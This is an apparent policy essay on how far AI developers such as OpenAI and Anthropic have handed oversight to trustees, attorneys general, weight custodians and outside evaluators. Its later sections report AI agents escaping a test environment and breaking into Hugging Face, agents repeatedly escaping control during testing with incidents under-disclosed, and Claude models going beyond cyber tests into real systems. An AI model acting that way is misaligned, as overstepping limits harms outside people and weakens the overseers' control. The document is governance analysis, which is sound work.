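Anthropic's trustees can choose directors but can't order the company to hold back a model. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT, and a committee of the Foundation's board can also halt a release. OpenAI has made commitments about these powers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it can't cancel those commitments by itself.

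It is less clear here who gave power to whom. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a business under its control in 2019 to raise money, so the nonprofit had full control first and later gave much of it up. But the company's managers and investors are the ones who would gain from ending the nonprofit's oversight, so for the six questions they count as the developer and the Foundation counts as the trustee.

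### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and they had the legal power to do so. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors left the board.

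The board still had its legal power. The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they would have been left in control of a company with almost no staff. Under the gift-tax test, their control was complete with respect to Microsoft, yet Microsoft and the employees reversed their most important decision in less than a week. A donor who has given away shares can't do this, because the shares stay with the recipient, whereas an AI company's researchers can resign whatever its documents provide.

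Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least that month. That is a lot to conclude from one dispute, in which the directors gave the public almost no reasons and were removing a popular chief executive, not delaying a model. If they had held back one release and published evidence of the danger, fewer employees would probably have threatened to leave. Employees could still revolt over a blocked model, particularly if they thought it was safe and expected it to raise the value of their shares.

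### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take the business out of the nonprofit's control and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its proposal to end the nonprofit's control, and on 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring.

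The Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N. OpenAI set out the main terms in a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025):

- While the Foundation holds the Class N stock, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
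- The board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- On those matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh stockholders' financial interests.

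The last term is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the two. Jennings secured much the same terms as a condition of her "Statement of No Objection" to the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The Foundation can remove directors, but under the company's charter, so can a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, though the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Lawyers who had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan pointed this out in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). If votes followed ownership, the other stockholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to remove a director in October 2025. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need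 about 78%. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors couldn't take over the board this way, but the threat of removal could make a director hesitate to put safety first.

### What OpenAI owes the attorneys general

The California memorandum has no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. If they disagree about its terms, a court in San Francisco decides. Anthropic's board could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy after only consulting the trust, but OpenAI's directors can't cancel the memorandum unless a public official agrees.

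They have more freedom to change the powers that the memorandum covers.

| Change | Who must agree | What California's attorney general gets |
|---|---|---|
| End the memorandum | The Foundation and the attorney general | A veto |
| Give up control of the company | The Foundation's board | 21 days' written notice |
| Weaken the Class N stock's rights in the charter | The Foundation's board, as well as the company | 21 days' written notice |
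| Change the committee's authority in a material way | The Foundation's board | Advance notice, with no set length |
| Change the contract that gives the committee its approval right | The Foundation and the company | A copy of any material change, promptly |
| Replace the committee's members | The Foundation's board | Nothing, if the chair stays off the company's board |

The largest gap is in the second row. The Foundation controls the company only "so long as" it holds the Class N stock, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock. Bonta could use the 21 days to demand information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court. He would have a strong case if the directors gave control away for nothing, because they owe their duties to the mission and the public. But he has no right of consent, so he would have to persuade a judge to stop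 the transfer.

The fourth row is harder to interpret. OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would break the memorandum. The notice requirement suggests that the Foundation may make smaller changes, and a court might have to decide how small they must be.

The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so members of the public can't enforce it and depend on the attorneys general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom Jennings's office describes in this case as "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain said that, in principle, either attorney general could step in if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

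Under the tax rule, an attorney general is not an adverse party. Bonta owns none of the company and would lose nothing of his own by agreeing to end the memorandum, so his consent would not count under paragraph (e), just as a trustee's does not. In judging oversight, though, other kinds of loss should count too. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and one who released OpenAI from its promises shortly before a disaster could lose the next election.

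California also has an economic reason not to be strict. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's contribution to the state, including thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters there. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta mentioned both the safety concessions and the promise to stay in California. If OpenAI wanted looser terms, it could threaten to expand elsewhere. Bonta's successors may also care less about AI than he does.

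Even so, an attorney general is a better check than an investor, who profits directly from a release. Having two attorneys general also helps, because if OpenAI won over one, it would still owe its promises to the other. Frederic Camp, by contrast, could change his trust with the help of either his mother or his half-brother.

### Directors on both boards

In early September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Kolter, a computer science professor, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's other members were therefore helping to run the company that the committee was supposed to restrain.

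Altman, who runs the company and sits on both boards, is plainly on the developer's side under the tax rules on whom a settlor can appoint as trustee. The outside directors are not employees, so they would not be on the tax law's list of subordinate people, but some have other ties to the company. In July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are customers that OpenAI profiles on its website.

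The overlap between the boards matters less than it would at an ordinary company. On safety and security, directors must put the mission first whichever board they are sitting on, so they don't owe conflicting duties. But *Not For Private Gain* noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security. The mission is also too vague to be an ascertainable standard, since a director who wanted to release a risky model could sincerely argue that humanity needed it soon.

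The attorneys general did require some separation. The committee's chair must stay off the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. By late October 2026, at least one other Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, though the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it. (A deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating companies signed the memorandum for the nonprofit, which gives some idea of how separate the two were.)

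On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He is probably the second separate director, although OpenAI may not have appointed him for that reason. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it enough. Because he said this publicly before his first meeting, he seems unlikely to approve a dangerous model quietly. But he and Kolter are far outnumbered on the Foundation's board.

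### The committee's record

Kolter testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony weakens Robert Weissman's criticism in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Weissman, of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter didn't disclose how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and a company that accepts a delay without complaint may not have lost much.

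A harder test came in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping from a test environment. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain, which reconstructed this sequence from OpenAI's disclosures, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee.

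OpenAI had not released the models involved, so a power to halt releases would have made no difference. The committee's wider approval right may have covered the tests, but it could only have helped if someone had brought them to the committee. A committee can be bypassed in this way without anyone intending it. As models become more dangerous during training and testing, a veto over their release covers less of the risk.

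The committee consists of part-time directors, and the advocates found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum obliges the company to lend the Foundation whatever staff and research it reasonably needs, without charge, but the directors would have to ask. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

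OpenAI had not amended the company's charter by early September, and there was no sign that it had done anything requiring the 21 days' notice. A public offering could change that. Dina said one was possible in 2027, and the memorandum does not forbid it. The Foundation would have to approve most new kinds of stock that can vote on directors, so its board could protect the Foundation's control if it wanted to. A coalition that includes a campaign of the Economic Security Project has asked Bonta to examine the Foundation's independence and revisit his agreement before any offering.

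### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accused them of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

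Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the memorandum. He could have used those laws against a developer that had never promised him anything. The memorandum sets no penalties, whereas the unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Bonta is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. He might still use the company's promises as evidence that it misled people, but the case is unlikely to settle how far a court would enforce the promises themselves.

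The lawsuit does provide some evidence that Bonta acts independently of OpenAI. He sued the company a year after letting it restructure, whereas Camp's half-brother went along with whatever Camp proposed. The lawsuit also shows how little Bonta could learn under the memorandum. OpenAI had agreed to hold quarterly meetings with senior staff and to provide "timely information" about its operations, yet Bonta resorted to a subpoena in September. He complained that OpenAI answered it mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

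Most lawsuits of this kind settle, and the two parties to this one can also change the memorandum by agreement. In a settlement, Bonta could demand a veto over any surrender of the Class N stock, or OpenAI could offer a large payment for looser terms.

### If the committee blocked a valuable model

Suppose the committee blocks a model that would earn the company $5 billion, and its managers are determined to release it. Neither they nor investors can overrule the committee, since even a two-thirds vote by investors would remove only some of the company's directors. The transfer is therefore complete with respect to managers and investors acting without the Foundation.

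The managers would do better to approach the Foundation's board, where most of the directors also serve the company. OpenAI has not published the committee's rules, which date from September 2024. Unless they prevent it, the board could replace every member of the committee the same afternoon, as long as the new chair doesn't sit on the company's board. The new committee could approve the model the next day, so the veto would have delayed the release by one day. Helen Wall, by comparison, could appoint only another independent trust company, which owed its duty to her family.

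The attorneys general could sue, and a judge might well find that directors who did this for money had broken their duty to the mission. But the directors would presumably say they had lost confidence in the committee's judgment, which would be hard to disprove.

The transfer is therefore only partly complete. OpenAI can't get out of the memorandum without Bonta's consent, and it can't end the Foundation's control without giving him 21 days to go to court. The committee's power to block a particular model depends on the Foundation's directors. The transfer would be much closer to complete if most of them served only the Foundation.

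Even independent directors might give in to the staff. The board did so in less than five days in 2023, although Microsoft and nearly all the employees who pressured it had no vote. The 21 days' notice would at least slow down a surrender of control.

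## Model weights and audit access while the developer keeps possession

OpenAI's safety committee can forbid the release of a model, but the company still has the model. A developer that wanted to bind itself more tightly could transfer the weights to someone else. Of the things a developer might hand over, weights look most like the property in an ordinary gift, because they can be delivered.

Once the mother has transferred her shares to the trustee, she no longer has them. Weights, though, are a file that can be copied, so a developer that sends a copy to an outside keeper can go on running and selling the model as before. It gives up control only if it also deletes its own copies or makes them unusable.

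### Escrow and custody of a key

In software escrow, a supplier deposits a copy of its source code with a neutral agent, who passes it to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. This protects the customer from losing the software, but the supplier keeps the original and can do what it likes with it.

A deposit of weights could still help an overseer. If a model caused an accident, investigators could examine the version responsible, even if the developer had since changed or deleted its own copy. But the agent would need frequent deposits. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already make small updates to model weights almost every week, so an agent who received a copy every three months would miss about a dozen versions.

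To give up control, the developer could encrypt its only copy of the weights and have a custodian hold the key. The file would stay on the developer's computers, but nobody could run the model without the custodian's help.

Handing over the weights and deleting every other copy could be a complete transfer, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it because nobody can prove that a file has no other copies. Training also leaves behind partly trained versions, and a developer that kept a late one would only have to repeat the last stage of training. Even a developer that did delete every version would still have the data, code and computers to train a replacement. Suppose the original model cost $500 million to train. Ball expects any given AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so the developer might then replace the model for about $50 million.

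The custodian loses control once it lets the developer decrypt the weights, because the developer can keep the decrypted copy. Special chips could prevent this by decrypting the weights internally and never releasing the decrypted file, but someone independent would have to inspect the chips. The custodian must also be independent, because a developer could still control a key held by its own lawyer, just as a donor can still control a share certificate left with their own broker.

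A company that sells a model to the public needs constant access to the model's weights, so giving an outsider exclusive custody of them mainly suits a model that the developer has agreed not to use. No leading developer appears to have done this.

### A key that needs three of five holders

A single custodian might lose the key, sell it or go out of business. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into n shares so that any t of them are enough to rebuild it, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

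Suppose the key is the number 42, there are five holders, and any three should be able to rebuild it. Someone picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and writes down the formula f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x². The five holders receive the values of f for x = 1 to 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate the key. The first three, for example, calculate 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Two holders can't do this, because many different curves pass through their two points, each with a different key. Real keys are enormous, and real schemes keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. Whoever picks the random numbers knows the key, so the developer should not pick them.

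How much control the developer gives up depends on who holds the five shares. In the table, the developer has no other copy of the weights, and an ally is someone who would lose nothing by helping the developer, such as an investor who wants the model released.

| Who holds the shares | What the developer needs to rebuild the key | Refusals by independent holders that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
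| Developer 3, independent holders 2 | Nobody's help | Nothing would stop it |
| Developer 2, an ally 1, independent holders 2 | Its ally | Nothing would stop it |
| Developer 2, independent holders 3 | Any one independent holder | All three |
| Developer 1, independent holders 4 | Any two independent holders | Three of the four |
| Independent holders 5 | Any three independent holders | Three of the five |

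The first two versions are incomplete transfers. The third looks much better because independent holders have most of the shares, but the developer needs only one of them to agree and can ask each in turn. Frederic Camp could similarly choose whether to ask his mother or his half-brother.

In the last three versions, any three independent holders could also rebuild the key without the developer. If they obtained the encrypted file, they could run the model or leak it. Requiring four shares out of five would make this less likely, and if all five holders were independent, any two could stop the developer. But if two holders lost their shares, nobody could use the model again.

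### Publishing the weights

A developer that puts its weights on the internet for anyone to download can never get the downloaded copies back. In the First Circuit's phrase, it has cut the strings, even if it keeps its own copy, because it has given up control over what other people do with the model.

Publishing a model's weights gives nobody power over the developer, which can still train whatever it wants next. Outside researchers gain a sort of permanent audit right, since they can study the published model indefinitely without asking permission, but this right doesn't cover the next model or the company's behavior. Ball points out that people who download the weights can also remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. In 2025 he thought the benefits of publishing the most advanced models probably still outweighed the extra risks, but that this could change.

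A review can change a developer's decision to publish a model's weights only if it happens before publication. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists one example in its *Updates*. It made recommendations about the experiments that OpenAI used to judge the dangers of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025.

A developer might also transfer a model privately, for instance to a buyer or a partner. loops reports that Anthropic's charter of September 2026 requires the company to notify its Long-Term Benefit Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, and presumes the notice is meant to let the trust stop the transfer through the directors it elects. The duty does not cover models that stay at Anthropic, and it is unclear how capable a model must be for the duty to apply.

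### Who lets the evaluators in

Developers usually keep the weights when outsiders examine their AI models. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models.

All three seem to depend on developers' consent. The American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It expected to receive major new models before and after release and to suggest safety improvements. It did not say who could end the agreements or who would decide what to publish.

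The British institute has shown that it will publish bad news about a model. In August 2026 it reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that it had asked to break into a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 attempts and affected real people and organisations. The institute's report must have been uncomfortable for both sides, since the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did at the time. But the report doesn't show whether Anthropic could have prevented publication or could refuse to supply the next model.

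In its largest exercise, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally over four weeks. METR noted in the report where the companies had redacted information important to its conclusions. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of the exercise, the companies had no right to approve the final report but could leave unannounced. If so, a company that expected bad findings could have left, and the public might never have known that it took part.

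### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low, each time relying on material the public couldn't see. For a review of a 2025 report, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions that mattered most to its assessment, and received answers it could not publish. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) read a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one.

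Even so, METR can criticize developers bluntly. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had partly relied on a survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because it had other evidence about what the model could do. Based on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its reviews of both the original and the expected revision so readers could see what had changed.

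METR's review of October 2026 concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

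Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

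Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a critical review that it could have blocked. But a veto leaves the transfer of oversight incomplete even if the developer never uses it, just as the father's unused power to revoke left the gift incomplete in Guggenheim. Readers who know about the veto also have to wonder whether the developer suppressed other critical reviews.

METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It received far more internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's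 early-warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company had told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a best estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

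Because METR has the right to disclose redactions, readers learn that a better-informed outsider found the public wording too reassuring, though they still can't check the 1.97 figure. Anthropic could have prevented that disclosure if it had kept its earlier veto.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whether or not other companies did the same. In October Mowshowitz interpreted this as the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development that Anthropic would carry out alone.

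Anthropic had begun giving independent evaluators access by 15 October 2026, when it published *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

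Evaluators inside the company can learn things that visitors can't. Anthropic expects them to watch models develop during training, follow its decisions and talk to its staff, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Preparing records for an evaluator can also reveal problems before the evaluator examines anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that, while gathering records for METR in August, the company discovered a set its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

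A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Embedded evaluators differ in this respect from the supervisors regulators place inside banks, whom Amodei had compared them to, because a bank supervisor's right to be there comes from the law and the bank can't dismiss one it dislikes. Gyges also considered METR too small and too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

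Anthropic seems able to revoke METR's access on its own, since it has not announced that anyone else must agree. Doing so would have some negative consequences for Anthropic, because it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But the pledge doesn't name METR, so Anthropic could keep it by switching to a more accommodating evaluator. Charles Sanford's gift was incomplete for the same reason, since he kept the power to choose new beneficiaries.

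Anthropic already has another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, which it chose in September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations itself, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A month after choosing Accenture, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture may do excellent work, but it has more to lose than METR if Anthropic is unhappy with it. Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026.

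The table below sets out the terms of access. Where it says "unclear", public statements don't settle the point.

| Access | Who grants it | For how long | Who can end it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's exercise with four companies | Each company | Four weeks | Each company, on URIBurner's account | METR, after redactions |
| METR's October review | Anthropic | One review | Unclear | Anthropic could veto or redact anything |
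| METR's November review | Anthropic | One review | Unclear | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Probably Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, but it has published critical findings |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developers | Before and after major releases | Unclear | Unclear |

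Even a permanent right of access would have limits. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, warns that the evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. Nothing in Anthropic's announcements lets METR delay a model. Evaluators also lack agreed methods, so permanent access is less useful to them than to accountants, who know what a correct set of books looks like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" when companies don't yet make standard safety claims that anyone could verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

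### Duties that a developer can't cancel

Some laws now impose duties that AI developers cannot end by giving notice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

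SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check any of this. The developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying it used none. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

The developer also writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. A developer must therefore have a framework and follow it, but it keeps much of the power to decide what the framework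 requires.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The act doesn't require an outside audit either.

The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders more power by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand the access it needs. The Act's duties for developers of these models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, though they may do the testing themselves.

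A code of practice under the Act adds regular outside review. Developers that sign it promise to have independent evaluators examine their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that stopped following the code would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Legislatures can repeal or override these laws, and developers can ask them to. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to engage outside evaluators, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* it called for a government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. But Mowshowitz says the company also shared a draft bill with the US Congress that would have overridden significant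 parts of state law. He thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, and Amodei later conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

On the second question, about consent, a developer needs the legislature's agreement to undo a law. Legislators act in public and would answer to voters if a disaster followed, so getting a law repealed would be much harder for a developer than ending a contract with an evaluator.

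### The six questions applied to access

Anthropic can probably end METR's access on its own, which is enough to make the transfer of future access incomplete. It can also move the work to Accenture or restrict what the six employees may see. It can't cut off METR's funding, but it could leave METR's questions unanswered. The limit on Anthropic's power to redact is also weak. A company decides what to make public, so "non-public information" covers most of what an evaluator would want to report. METR's right to disclose redactions partly makes up for this, at least for the November review.

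The European Commission's power to examine a model fits the completed-gift test much better. A developer that sells its model in Europe can't revoke that power, transfer it to a more lenient regulator or comply by staying silent, though nobody can be sure how often the Commission will use it.

Even without a law behind the evaluators, a developer can't take back a finding once METR has published it, just as the Guggenheim father couldn't take back income that had already reached his children. If Anthropic dismissed all six evaluators tomorrow, anyone could still read that METR found the company's evidence inadequate in May and far from adequate in October, and regulators, customers and courts could still use those judgments.

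Unpublished findings are much less secure than published ones. A great deal depends on whether the evaluator may publish unfinished work after losing access, as with the audit contract that the developer could end on 30 days' notice. It is not clear whether METR could. An evaluator that often publishes small findings has less to lose than one that saves everything for an annual report.

Published findings also go out of date. METR's November review described the models that Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier. If Anthropic had ended METR's access the next day, the review would have stayed online, but it would not have covered any models Anthropic trained later.

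## How much commitment a revocable transfer still gives

Anthropic can probably end METR's access whenever it likes, but if it did so halfway through a critical review, it would face hostile headlines, questions from regulators and perhaps some resignations. The six questions cover only what a developer is free to do, so the verdict is "incomplete" even if taking a power back would lead half the developer's staff to leave.

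A developer's revocation cost is everything it would lose in votes, money, time, legal exposure and reputation by taking a power back. If that cost is high enough, a power the developer can legally revoke may still bind it in most disputes. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, first in bargaining and later in central banking, where governments hand a power to outsiders and then often want it back.

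### Promises that become unattractive to keep

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500,000 for a house, and the seller would accept anything above $400,000. Each knows the other could give way. The buyer then signs a contract with a third person, promising to forfeit $100,000 if he pays more than $410,000, and shows it to the seller. The seller now has to accept $410,000 or lose the sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls having the idea in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

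The forfeit only has to exceed $90,000, the most the buyer could gain by breaking his word.

Schelling's buyer binds himself in order to gain an advantage over someone else, whereas a developer that submits to oversight mainly binds its own later self. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why that is hard. In one of their examples, a government that doesn't want houses built on a floodplain announces that it won't pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, protecting them makes sense. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams, even if its announcement was sincere. The committee for the Nobel Prize (2004), which honoured the two economists, described this as a problem of time consistency, in which the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan when the time comes to carry it out.

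A developer that needs recruits and the goodwill of regulators may promise to accept an outside veto. A few years later it has both, and the veto no longer does anything for it except stop it from selling a finished model. Anyone who foresees this will discount the promise from the start.

A law against building on the floodplain would solve the problem there. Nobody has managed to write a comparable rule for releasing AI models, so developers give the decision to people instead. Governments did much the same with inflation. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. He remembers referees objecting that an independent central bank was only a "superficial veil" that a government could remove whenever it liked. Rogoff thought that frictions and barriers might be enough to make the independence real.

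### An override with a price

In Lohmann's model in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), a policymaker appoints a conservative central banker and can dismiss him, but only at a loss. The banker can keep inflation low in ordinary times, when dismissing him isn't worth the loss, but gives way in an extreme shock, when it would be.

Geraats (2005) works through a version of this model in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*. Suppose inflation would end up d points away from the rate the government wants. The government's loss is ½d², which rises faster than the gap itself. If the government loses C by overriding the bank, it leaves the bank alone as long as ½d² is no more than C, so d can be as large as √(2C). When C is ½, the bank can let inflation be one point away from what the government wants, and C has to quadruple to 2 before the bank can let it be two points away.

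A simpler version works for AI. Suppose a trustee can veto any model, and overriding each veto would gain the developer between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The developer overrides whenever its gain exceeds its revocation cost, c.

| Revocation cost (c) | Vetoes that hold | Share of all the money at stake that those vetoes cover | Average value of the override to the developer, per veto |
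|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 1% | $40.5 million |
| $60 million | 60% | 36% | $8 million |
| $100 million | All | All | Nothing |

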